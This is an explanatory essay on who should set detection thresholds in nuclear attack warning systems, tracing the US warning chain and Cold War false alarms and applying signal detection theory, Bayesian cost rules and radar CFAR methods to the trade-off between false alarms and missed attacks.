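# Who should set the alarm threshold in nuclear attack warning

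## How a sensor signal becomes an attack warning

A nuclear attack warning system is the network of sensors, computers, command posts and written procedures that a state uses to try to detect incoming missiles before they land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still depend on such systems. Warning gives bombers time to leave their bases. It also gives a leader the option of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after warning of an attack but before its warheads arrive, so a false warning could start a nuclear war.

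When a sensor registers heat or a radar echo, the system treats the signal as a detection only if it reaches a threshold. Somebody has to set that threshold by deciding how strong or how missile-like the signal must be. Raising it reduces false alarms (reports of attack when there is none) but increases misses (real attacks that the system does not report). Engineers, military commanders and political leaders can each claim the right to choose. The choice arises at several points in the system, and their claims are hard to compare without knowing where those points are.

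The US system is the best documented publicly, largely because false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to investigations. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, divides the system into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. It lists four command posts: NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate to it in Maryland. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives times for the steps in the warning process. An intercontinental missile took 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine off the coast took 9 to 12.

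### The first minutes

Suppose one intercontinental missile leaves a Soviet silo in the early 1980s. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the burning motor. Because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, the system compares the signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. The first threshold in the chain is how close the match must be. It has to be loose enough to detect a launch but strict enough not to overwhelm the staff with irrelevant detections, a balance that Hart and Goldwater called "a continuing problem".

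On Marsh's timeline, a quick-look report flags a possible launch within about 30 seconds. Over the next minute and a half, the system adds a probable launch point and a direction, and half a minute later it labels the event a threat or no threat. The system can delay the first report to rule out a natural cause.

Warning systems also use filters, which are rules that discard a class of signals, such as those from known satellites, before they can raise an alarm. NORAD's Space Center checked suspicious objects against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects already in space, and a separate Solar Center reported solar activity. Such checks are weakest in borderline cases. On 3 October 1979, for example, a coastal radar picked up a rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and generated a false report of launch and impact.

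US Strategic Command, which succeeded SAC in 1992, set out the logic of these steps in a 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy, and Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes it at length, with the caution that a later edition may have replaced it. Strategic Command distinguishes three warning roles:

- Detection is the identification of a missile launch, nuclear explosion or similar event against noise, such as aurora and solar glare, and against the known satellites.
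- Discrimination is the analysis that separates events threatening US interests from events that do not, by direction, location and the like.
- Notification is the transmission of the results to command centres, by computer or by voice.

According to the instruction, the system's performance in each role is related to how many anomalous reports it produces. That relationship is "adjustable", although the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Strategic Command thus acknowledges that there is a tradeoff and that people can adjust it separately in each of the three roles. The definition does not assign this adjustment to anyone.

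Discrimination is the least obvious of the three places to set a threshold, but an incident in March 1980 shows how one works there. Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, as they often did. Early in a flight, the computers can project only a spread of possible impact points, called the "fan", and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a White House memorandum, records that senior officers conferred for five minutes, until the computers placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. The sensors had detected real missiles, and the alarm came from the rule about how much of a fan may touch North America before an event counts as a threat. SI 534-16 defines a threat broadly, as any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii,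 US forces or allies.

### Radar and the site crew

The missile climbs into view of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, within ten minutes of launch. The system's computers have to form a track, a series of echoes consistent with one object on one path, before they can predict anything. From the track, they compute where the object is going and roughly where it was launched. Dickson's *Atop the world*, a *Stars and Stripes* report from the Greenland site, describes two airmen at the screens in a dim room, with a telephone within arm's reach.

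The crew adds its own judgment. At Pave Paws, the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles, the operator also said how confident they were in each report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). NORAD's Missile Warning Center also telephoned the sites to ask whether an indication was valid.

Written release criteria limit this discretion by stating when a crew must send a missile report. The clearest published example concerns the crews who warn US forces abroad of shorter-range missiles, and who accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Hayes shows that SI 534-16 defines two errors for these crews. A "false report" is one that a crew releases for an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria, so even a correct report of a real launch is a false report if the launch did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is an event that met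 the criteria but that the operator did not release. The criteria are in an attached table, so whoever writes that table decides what counts as an operator's mistake.

### Two kinds of evidence

Satellite and radar reports come together at NORAD. The US system relies on dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation of an attack by two types of sensor that use different physical effects, normally infrared and radar. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it will not return a radar echo on a ballistic path. *Defensive Watch* described the working rule as taking no significant action until a second source verifies the first, unless there is early and substantial evidence from one source. That exception requires another threshold, for how substantial the evidence must be, and the article gave no value for it.

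In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander combined the site reports with the findings of the Space, Solar and Intelligence Centers to produce a confidence assessment. The commander reported high confidence if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat, and low confidence otherwise.

Marsh tried to calculate how much a second sensor reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. NORAD had recorded six serious false alarms in six years, so Marsh assumed that they occur at random at a rate λ of one a year. The chance that another follows within *k* minutes is 1 − e^(−λk), or about λk for small values. For a mistaken launch, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes of a thirty-minute missile flight, so *k* is 27 minutes. Dividing 27 by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives a chance of about 0.00005. The average wait for such a coincidence is about 19,500 years, compared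 with perhaps one year if a single family of sensors were enough. Marsh thought even this too pessimistic, since the two alarms would also have to come from different families and agree on launch and impact points. But the calculation assumes that the alarms are independent, so it would not hold if one cause corrupted both channels. The six alarms also include cases in which no sensor had detected anything, so their rate is a poor guide to how often sensors err.

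Waiting for the second sensor takes time. Marsh put the second detection between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. That delay is tolerable for an intercontinental missile, but if the missile comes from a nearby submarine, a detection at 9.5 minutes leaves about two and a half minutes before impact and no time to order a launch. A rule that protects well against false alarms can thus come close to missing a real attack, because the system confirms it too late for the president to act.

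### Three conferences

Officers at the command posts evaluate a possible launch together, by telephone, in up to three stages. Any of the four duty officers could call a *missile display conference*, the first stage, to look at the data. If NORAD's commander judged that a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* added the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Marsh wrote in 1985. The thesis gives NORAD's counts for the others:

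| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests, and the Joint Chiefs' decision to revise the criteria for convening a display conference. The zeros in the last column also call for caution, because by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably halt the process if the sensor site did not confirm the threat. Both columns therefore partly reflect the thresholds officials had set. The counts are also uncertain. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists a false alarm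 on 6 June 1980 among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers contained it below that level.

Practice also departed from the formal order. In a report forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a deputy director at the Pentagon centre, not NORAD's commander, had called the threat assessment conference of 9 November 1979. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon duty officer called another, although every command post already believed the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explained that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

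### What sets the forces moving

Protective action has a separate threshold, which was very low in 1980. SAC's duty officer was instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, noted that SAC sent crews to start their engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous. During the Kuril launches, SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent because the aircraft had only minutes to escape and starting their engines did not commit anyone to an attack.

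Some actions were also triggered by a step in the warning procedure rather than by evidence of an attack. On 3 June 1980, Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because a threat assessment conference was under way, although the officer who called the conference had done so to close the matter.

The president decides whether to retaliate. According to the Department of Defense's 2020 *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, the president does this after hearing from senior advisers in a conference provided by the command system. No sensor reading triggers retaliation automatically, but the decision still involves a threshold for evidence. Marsh distinguished "launch under attack", which requires high confidence and evidence from two sensor families, from "launch on warning", which requires only low confidence. Many writers treat the terms as synonyms, but in Marsh's usage, a president who moves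 from launch under attack to launch on warning has lowered the threshold.

The president would have little time to make that choice. Marsh estimated 13.5 to 20.5 minutes in an attack by intercontinental missiles, assuming conferences of about a minute each. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer cited in The Japan Times (2017), estimated ten minutes at most.

### Alarms that no sensor raised

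The best-known American false alarms began in the equipment that handled warning data, not in the sensors. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass raid entered NORAD's live warning display by mistake. In June 1980, a failed chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages put random 2s where zeros belonged, and SAC's screens showed first 2 missiles and then 200. The satellites and radars were working both times and had detected no attack, so raising the sensor thresholds would not have prevented either false alarm.

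Unlike an equipment fault, a threshold error starts with something real, such as a rocket body or a training launch, that meets a criterion it should not have met. A stricter criterion would have prevented the error but made the system more likely to miss a real attack. An equipment fault can often be fixed without adding that risk. GAO made much the same distinction in 1981. It found that the test-data and chip failures were preventable, but that erroneous indications from the radars could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Sensor detections and changes to the sensors' own set-up accounted for all 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. NORAD spokesmen guessed that computers or communications sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records.

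Settings further down the chain still mattered after a fault occurred. The chip's false numbers bypassed every sensor threshold, and SAC's rule was to alert crews on any indication of an attack, so the crews ran to their aircraft. The alarm went no further because officers compared it with data coming directly from the sensors, which showed no missiles. SAC afterwards told its duty officer to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

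SAC made that change to its own rule. The Joint Chiefs revised the criteria for display conferences, and NORAD's commander took over the release of all outgoing warning messages. Under SI 534-16, review and configuration control boards govern changes to procedures and system design. Each body can change its own setting, but the effect depends on the other settings. A sensitive satellite is tolerable only while later stages reject most of what it detects, and a cautious president gains little from high confidence that arrives too late. This raises the questions of who should choose these settings and whether one authority should be responsible for how they work together.

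## What moving a threshold does to false alarms and missed attacks

Whoever sets a threshold in this chain has to trade false alarms against misses. Signal detection theory describes that trade mathematically. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer who watches a varying voltage for a set time should decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. The theory came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, according to Acoustics Today (2021). David Green and John Swets later extended it to human perception, especially hearing, and doctors and weather forecasters now use it too. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, described their common problem as turning graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision.

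### Overlapping evidence

In its simplest form, the theory reduces all the evidence to one number, with higher values more typical of real cases. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. It supposes that healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 reduces the number of missed cases but increases the number of false alarms.

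Attack warning has the same structure, because sunlit cloud or electronic noise can produce some of the readings a missile does. Statisticians call the two kinds of error Type I and Type II, but sources differ on which is which. Marsh called a miss a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error, as does *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the US nuclear command system. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) follows the usual statistical convention, which is the reverse.

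The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks for one detector. It plots the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. Each threshold produces one pair of rates, called an operating point, and the curve joins all of these points. A very strict threshold, at which the detector hardly ever raises an alarm, gives a point near the bottom left, and a very lenient one, at which it nearly always does, gives a point near the top right. A detector no better than chance produces a straight diagonal line between those two corners. The better the detector, the further its curve bends towards the top left corner, which represents catching every attack with no false alarms.

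The slope of the curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading at that threshold is under attack than under no attack. If the threshold is lowered very slightly, so that the system now raises an alarm at readings of strength *x* that it used to ignore, detections rise in proportion to how probable such a reading is in an attack. False alarms rise in proportion to how probable it is when there is no attack, and the slope is the first probability divided by the second. In the glaucoma example, a pressure of 30 is about twice as probable in a diseased eye as in a healthy one, so the slope there is 2. At a pressure of 20, the slope is a half.

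Peterson and colleagues showed that a receiver that computes the likelihood ratio is the best design under every definition of "best" then in use. Engineers can therefore design a detector before anyone has decided how to weigh a false alarm against a miss. Whoever picks a point on the curve makes that judgment.

### The best threshold

Suppose a sensor produces a reading and the system must either raise an alarm or stay silent. The expected harm from silence is the probability of an attack, given the reading, multiplied by the harm a missed attack would cause. The expected harm from an alarm is the probability of no attack, given the reading, multiplied by the harm a false alarm would cause. An alarm is the better choice when silence has the higher expected harm.

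Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities. The odds of an attack after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the chance that any one decision concerns a real attack, the rule becomes:

alarm when likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor on the right is the odds against an attack, so the rarer attacks are, the stronger the evidence has to be. The evidence can be weaker if a miss is worse compared with a false alarm. Swets and colleagues credit the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

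Kaivanto and Steel define the costs of a false alarm and a miss as how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same situation. So the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to suffer an attack without warning than with it. In medicine, the cost of failing to diagnose an untreatable disease may be low, because the diagnosis would not have helped. By the same reasoning, a miss has a lower cost for a country that could absorb an attack and still retaliate than for one that would lose its forces before it could launch them.

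The harm from errors also depends on what action the alarm triggers. Swets and colleagues note that a less invasive biopsy reduced the harm of a false alarm in breast screening, and that radiologists may have responded by adopting a more lenient threshold. They add that when actions are graded, each can have its own threshold. SAC's low threshold for starting bomber engines in 1980 is consistent with this.

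The base rate can matter as much as the costs. Kaivanto and Steel worked out the best threshold for the same weak tuberculosis test in three populations, with the same costs in each. In the United States, where they put the prevalence at 0.05%, the best threshold would wrongly flag 1.6% of healthy people. In Romania, with a prevalence of 0.12%, it would flag 10%, and in Lusaka province in Zambia, with 0.87%, it would flag 78%.

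Nobody has a reliable base rate for nuclear attack, and many people would refuse to put numbers on the harm from a false alarm or a missed attack. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) describes a method that requires neither. The decision-maker sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then chooses the test that detects the most real cases within that limit. On a ROC curve, this means finding the permitted false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and reading the detection rate from the curve above it. Radar designers do something similar when they hold a radar's false-alarm rate constant while the background noise changes.

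The Neyman-Pearson rule and the cost rule both select points on the same curve. The first requires a person to set a limit on false alarms, while the second requires a base rate and a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. Setting a limit still implies such a judgment. For an assumed base rate, the slope of the curve at the chosen point shows how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for that point to be the best one.

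### A worked example

Suppose a sensor produces one reading a minute, each independent of the last. When there is no attack, the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an attack, the curve has a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the system gets only one reading of any attack. These numbers are invented, and no published source gives the real ones.

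A year has 525,600 minutes, so even a very small chance of error in each minute adds up. At a threshold of 4, noise alone triggers an alarm in about 32 of every million minutes, or about 17 times a year, and the system misses 2.3% of attacks. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false alarms to about 0.15 a year, or one every six or seven years, but increases the share of attacks missed to 15.9%.

The table assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year and adds a looser and a stricter threshold. The last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for each threshold to be the best choice.

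| Threshold | False alarms a year | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 710 | 0.13% | 1 in 710,000 | 530 million |
| 4 | 17 | 2.3% | 1 in 17,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 0.15 | 15.9% | 1 in 180 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 50% | about 1 in 2 | 8 |

At a threshold of 4, the system detects almost 98% of attacks, but only about 1 alarm in 17,000 is real because attacks are so rare. In an average thousand years, the system would report one real attack and about 17,000 false ones. Even at a threshold of 5, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right about 179 times out of 180 but would ignore a real attack the other time.

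The last column comes from the rule for the best threshold. For these two normal curves, the likelihood ratio at a reading of *x* is e^(6*x* − 18), which is about 403 at a reading of 4 and about 163,000 at 5. The odds against an attack in any minute are about 526 million to 1. Dividing those odds by the likelihood ratio gives a cost ratio of about 1.3 million at a threshold of 4 and about 3,200 at 5.

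Raising the threshold by one unit changes the implied cost ratio by a factor of about 400. Advocates of political control argue that this ratio is a political value. But whoever chose a threshold of 4 did not necessarily believe that a miss was 1.3 million times as bad as a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel treat such implied values as a reconstruction of what would justify the threshold, which may have been chosen out of convention or habit. The calculation is still a useful check, because people who see the number can say whether they would defend it.

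The implied cost ratio depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, 2019) applied the likelihood-ratio rule to attack warning, using data on wars between 1816 and 2007. It put the yearly chance of an attack on NATO at 8.8%, counting wars of every size. Using that base rate in the worked example lowers the implied cost ratio at a threshold of 4 from 1.3 million to about 15,000. Two people who agree about the costs could therefore still want different thresholds because they disagree about how likely an attack is.

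Standley and colleagues concluded that no realistic false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation might be of any size. They thought such a launch could be rational if the warning system could establish an upper limit on the attack, such as ten missiles that would each kill at most a million people. But they set the probability of detection at one, so their calculation covers false alarms but not missed attacks. They took 0.001 as a false-alarm probability that is hard to achieve, based on work on radar imaging. Whether that is good enough for a warning system depends on the period it covers. A probability of 0.001 a year would be excellent, whereas 0.001 a minute would produce about 526 false alarms a year.

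A Neyman-Pearson limit avoids the argument over base rates, but a stricter limit on false alarms still means missing more attacks. In the worked example, a limit of one false alarm a year puts the threshold at about 4.6, and the system misses 8.4% of attacks. A limit of one false alarm a decade puts the threshold at about 5.1, and the system misses about 18%.

False alarms are harder to control in real sensors than in this example, partly because real sensors make many more decisions. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin, 1994) points out that a sensor searching for targets examines millions of separate elements of its view, so engineers often require a false-alarm probability of one in a hundred million or less for each. If the sensor in the example tested a thousand independent patches of sky every minute, a threshold of 4 would give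 nearly 17,000 false alarms a year.

How much a higher threshold reduces false alarms also depends on the shape of the noise. Weiner and Rocklin are confident that raising a threshold suppresses ordinary electronic noise, because engineers understand its statistics well. They lack that confidence when the sensor must tell a warhead from a decoy, because the link between an object's physical properties and the sensor's measurements is less well understood and less repeatable. Many false alarms in attack warning are of this second kind. Suppose that once a year a rocket body or a glint of sunlight gives the sensor in the example a reading of 7. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 then reduces false alarms from about 18 a year to just over 1, whereas the normal curve alone would predict 0.15. Raising it to 6 would hardly reduce them further, and the system would miss half of all attacks.

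### Adding a second sensor

Dual phenomenology can reduce false alarms without a very strict threshold on either sensor. Suppose the system in the example gains a second, equally accurate sensor whose errors are independent of the first's, and each sensor has a threshold of 3. Alone, each would produce about 710 false alarms a year and miss 0.13% of attacks.

If the system requires both sensors to agree, the chance of a false alarm in any minute is the square of the chance for one sensor, which gives about 1 false alarm a year. The system misses an attack if either sensor misses it, which happens in 0.27% of attacks. Both error rates are much lower than those of a single sensor with a threshold of 4. If the system instead accepts a report from either sensor, it misses only about two attacks in a million but produces about 1,400 false alarms a year.

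The same method extends to larger groups. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) uses it to compare voting rules for an imagined alliance whose members decide jointly whether to retaliate. If each of *n* members has the same chance *q* of voting for retaliation by mistake, the chance that all of them do is *q* to the power *n*, and the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* of them do. For three sensors like those above, requiring at least two to agree gives about 3 false alarms a year and misses roughly 1 attack in 180,000.

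All of these figures assume that the sensors err independently. Aambø makes this assumption about the alliance's members but concedes that it is highly unlikely to hold, since they would share intelligence and influence each other. Weiner and Rocklin apply the same condition to missile defence, where two layers that each let through 10% of warheads together let through 1% only if they operate independently.

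Errors that affect both sensors at once can greatly increase the total even when they are rare. If 1% of each sensor's false alarms, or about 7 a year, come from something that also fools the other sensor, the rule that both must agree produces about 8 false alarms a year instead of 1. If every false alarm had a shared cause, the second sensor would prevent none of them, and the total would return to 710. Similarly, if 1% of each sensor's misses came from jamming that blinded both, a system that needs only one sensor to raise the alarm would miss about eight times as many attacks as it would if the sensors failed independently.

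Reports from two sensors can also share a cause that arises after the data leave the sensors. If one computer processes the data from both, a fault in it can produce two reports that look like separate confirmations. Swets and colleagues point out that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. Before relying on a rule that requires two channels to agree, its designers therefore need to identify what those channels share, including power supplies, software and the people who interpret the data.

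The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD assigned confidence to attack warnings during the Cold War. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. Strategic intelligence reflects the state of relations between the two countries, so in a crisis it could remain positive for weeks. During that time, a false alarm from either the satellites or the radars would be enough to produce high confidence.

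In the worked example, the crisis replaces the both-sensors rule with the either-sensor rule. US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Over that period, the either-sensor rule would produce about 117 false alarms, while the both-sensors rule would have about a 1 in 13 chance of producing one. Stricter sensor thresholds would reduce both figures but increase the ratio between them.

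Accepting weaker evidence in a crisis is reasonable because the base rate of attack has gone up. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, an estimate of probability made before the sensor data arrive. Suppose the chance of an attack rose to 1 in 100 over a 30-day crisis. The base rate for each minute would be about 120 times its normal level, and the best threshold for a single sensor would fall by 0.8. A sensor that normally gave one false alarm a year would then give them at a rate of about 35 a year. By contrast, accepting an alarm from either sensor, instead of requiring both, multiplies false alarms by about 1,500. A rule that counts intelligence as one vote of equal weight can therefore relax the standard far more than the added danger justifies.

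Blair also described how, in a crisis, NORAD treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive indication of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. This reduces the risk of missing an attack that begins by disabling the sensors, but it also means that an ordinary breakdown can count as evidence of an attack.

### A better detector or a different threshold

Adding an independent sensor reduced both false alarms and misses, which no change of threshold on the original sensor could have done. The added sensor moved the ROC curve, while a new threshold only moves the operating point along the curve. Officials may describe either change as an improvement. To justify a better detector, they need evidence that it works and is worth the money, but for a new threshold they also need a reason for preferring one kind of error to the other.

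For two normal curves of equal width, the quality of the detector depends only on what Weiner and Rocklin call the *k* factor, the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation. It is 6 in the worked example. If a better sensor raised it to 7, the system would still have 0.15 false alarms a year at a threshold of 5, but it would miss only 2.3% of attacks. With the original sensor, achieving that miss rate required a threshold of 4, which produced 17 false alarms a year.

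Better processing can also move the curve without any new sensor. The both-sensors rule discards information because each sensor passes on only a yes or a no, so a reading just below the threshold has the same effect as a reading of zero. If the system instead added the two readings and raised an alarm when the total reached 6.55, it would still produce about one false alarm a year but miss only 0.006% of attacks, compared with 0.27%. However, one faulty sensor reporting a 7 could then trigger an alarm even if the other reported nothing. The both-sensors rule prevents this, so it may be the safer choice where equipment faults are a greater danger than noise.

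Filters are harder to classify. A filter that discards only satellites with accurately known orbits removes false alarms and hardly any real attacks, so it improves the detector. A filter that discards all slow objects also discards any slow weapon, so it at least partly trades false alarms for missed attacks.

In a hypothetical example from breast screening, Swets and colleagues compare two thresholds for recalling a patient, a 5% and a 2% estimated probability of cancer. The 5% threshold detects 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recalls 20 of every 100 healthy women. The 2% threshold detects 95 and wrongly recalls 50. Both thresholds lie on the same curve, and choosing between them requires judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall.

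They also report an experiment that moved the curve. Six general radiologists first read a set of mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their detection rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept detection at 67% and reduced false alarms from 20% to 8%. In a hospital with 1,000 cases, 32% of them cancers, radiologists could use the improvement to find 42 more cancers or prevent 82 false alarms.

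Engineers who improve a warning sensor face the same choice as the radiologists with their better detector. They can set the threshold to keep the old false-alarm rate and detect more attacks, or set it higher and have fewer false alarms. If nobody chooses explicitly, the new equipment's default setting determines which benefit they get.

Weiner and Rocklin show that improving a sensor's accuracy makes warheads easier to tell from decoys only until measurement error is small compared with the natural variation among the objects. With good decoys, even a perfect sensor would make mistakes.

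It can also be hard to tell whether a detector has improved or only its threshold has moved. Swets and colleagues warn that two pairs of error rates are not enough to show which has happened. An analyst needs the whole curve, and therefore many cases in which the truth is known. Hospitals can get such cases from biopsies and years of follow-up. Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack for them to detect, so analysts have to estimate their miss rates from test launches, simulations and assumptions about how an attacker would behave.

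## The case for engineers

The argument for leaving thresholds to engineers begins with how noise affects false alarms. Weiner and Rocklin show that when a radar looks for a steady signal in ordinary electronic noise, the chance of a false alarm depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the noise. The same threshold can therefore produce more false alarms in one receiver than in another, or more in summer than in winter.

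Small changes in noise have large effects on the false alarm rate. If the noise power follows an exponential distribution, a common assumption in radar, the chance that noise alone exceeds the threshold is e^(−threshold / average noise). A threshold of 13.8 times the average noise gives a false alarm in one decision in a million. If the average noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, the ratio falls to 6.9 and false alarms become a thousand times more frequent, occurring in one decision in a thousand.

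On this view, most threshold changes maintain existing policy. If a general or a minister had to approve each one, the threshold would stay fixed while the error rates changed with the weather and the age of the equipment. The settings also affect each other, so a layman who changes one can make the whole system worse without knowing it.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Many radars now adjust their thresholds automatically by a method called constant false-alarm-rate detection. Rohling (1983), in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations*, sets out the procedure. The radar divides its view into small cells and does the following for each one:

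1. It estimates the local noise, usually by averaging the readings in nearby cells. It skips the cells right next to the one under test, because a target's echo can spill into them.
2. It multiplies this estimate by a scaling factor, which gives the threshold.
3. It compares the cell's own reading with the threshold and declares a target if the reading is at least as high.

The scaling factor depends on the false-alarm rate that the radar's owner wants. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array Using FMCW Radar* (2025) gives the formula for the averaging method:

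factor = *M* × (*P*^(−1/*M*) − 1)

Here *M* is the number of nearby cells and *P* is the desired chance of a false alarm in each decision. With 16 cells and a chance of one in a million, the factor is about 21.9. With 56 cells it is 15.7, because a larger sample gives a more reliable estimate of the noise. If rain doubles the noise in all the cells, the threshold doubles and the false-alarm rate stays the same.

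The algorithm thus sets a new threshold for every cell on every scan, far more often than any person could. But it cannot calculate *P*, which someone has to enter. If they enter one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the factor falls from 21.9 to 12.5, so the radar detects weaker targets but also gives a hundred times as many false alarms.

The method also involves a less obvious choice, which is to hold the false-alarm rate constant and let the miss rate rise with the noise. For a target whose echo averages 100 times the noise and fluctuates from scan to scan in a way that radar engineers often assume, the 16-cell factor above gives a miss rate of about 19% per scan. If the noise doubles, the miss rate rises to about 35%. An attacker could have the same effect by jamming the radar with noise, so the miss rate could be highest during an attack. The choice is sensible if a flood of false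 alarms would make the radar useless.

Choosing how to estimate the noise takes expertise, because each method fails in different circumstances. Rohling points out that simple averaging sets the threshold too low at the edge of a patch of rain, where some of the nearby cells are clear, and so produces false detections. A variant averages the cells on each side separately and uses the higher figure, which helps at the edges. But it can miss targets that are close together, as several might well be in a mass attack. When Rohling simulated two equally strong targets close together, with 16 nearby cells, the variant detected neither, however strong the echoes were, because it counted each target as noise when testing the other.

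Rohling's solution was to sort the nearby readings by size and use one from a chosen rank, such as the median, so that a single strong echo has little influence. This requires a different scaling factor from averaging. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulation of drone detection with mobile-phone signals, uses the sorting method and warns that the factor for averaging would not produce the intended false-alarm rate. It sets the threshold by experiment instead, and calls its figure of one false alarm in 10,000 a design target, not a calibrated rate. *SA-GLRT-D* (2026), on another radar detector, also uses separate symbols for the false-alarm probability its designers assign in advance and the one they observe. Anyone who approves a false-alarm rate therefore needs to know whether the radar achieves it.

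### One false alarm a day

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had to choose a rate in the early 1950s, when they designed an automatic alarm for the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across Alaska and northern Canada that watched for Soviet bombers. *Distant-Early-Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes the work, which Naka led. An ordinary air-defence station of the time needed several hundred people, but the planners wanted only ten at each Arctic site. The crew would have other jobs, so the radar had to alert them when it detected something. People were also poor at watching for rare signals. In one test in a darkened room, they missed 40% of signals after 20 minutes.

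The first alarms used a commercial electrical meter. One needle moved with the output of the radar receiver, and the engineers set a second needle by hand at the threshold. When the two touched, they closed a circuit and a bell rang.

The designers wanted one false alarm a day. The radar checked six distance bands in each of 100 directions on every turn of its antenna, which turned twice a minute. That came to 1,728,000 decisions a day, so the chance of a false alarm in each had to be about 6 in 10 million. The designers also accepted a 90% chance of detecting an aircraft on any one scan, since the radar would have several chances to detect it. To meet both requirements, an echo had to be about 20 times as strong as the noise, and a B-29 bomber gave an echo that strong at up to about 70 nautical miles. The choice of false-alarm rate therefore helped to determine the radar's range.

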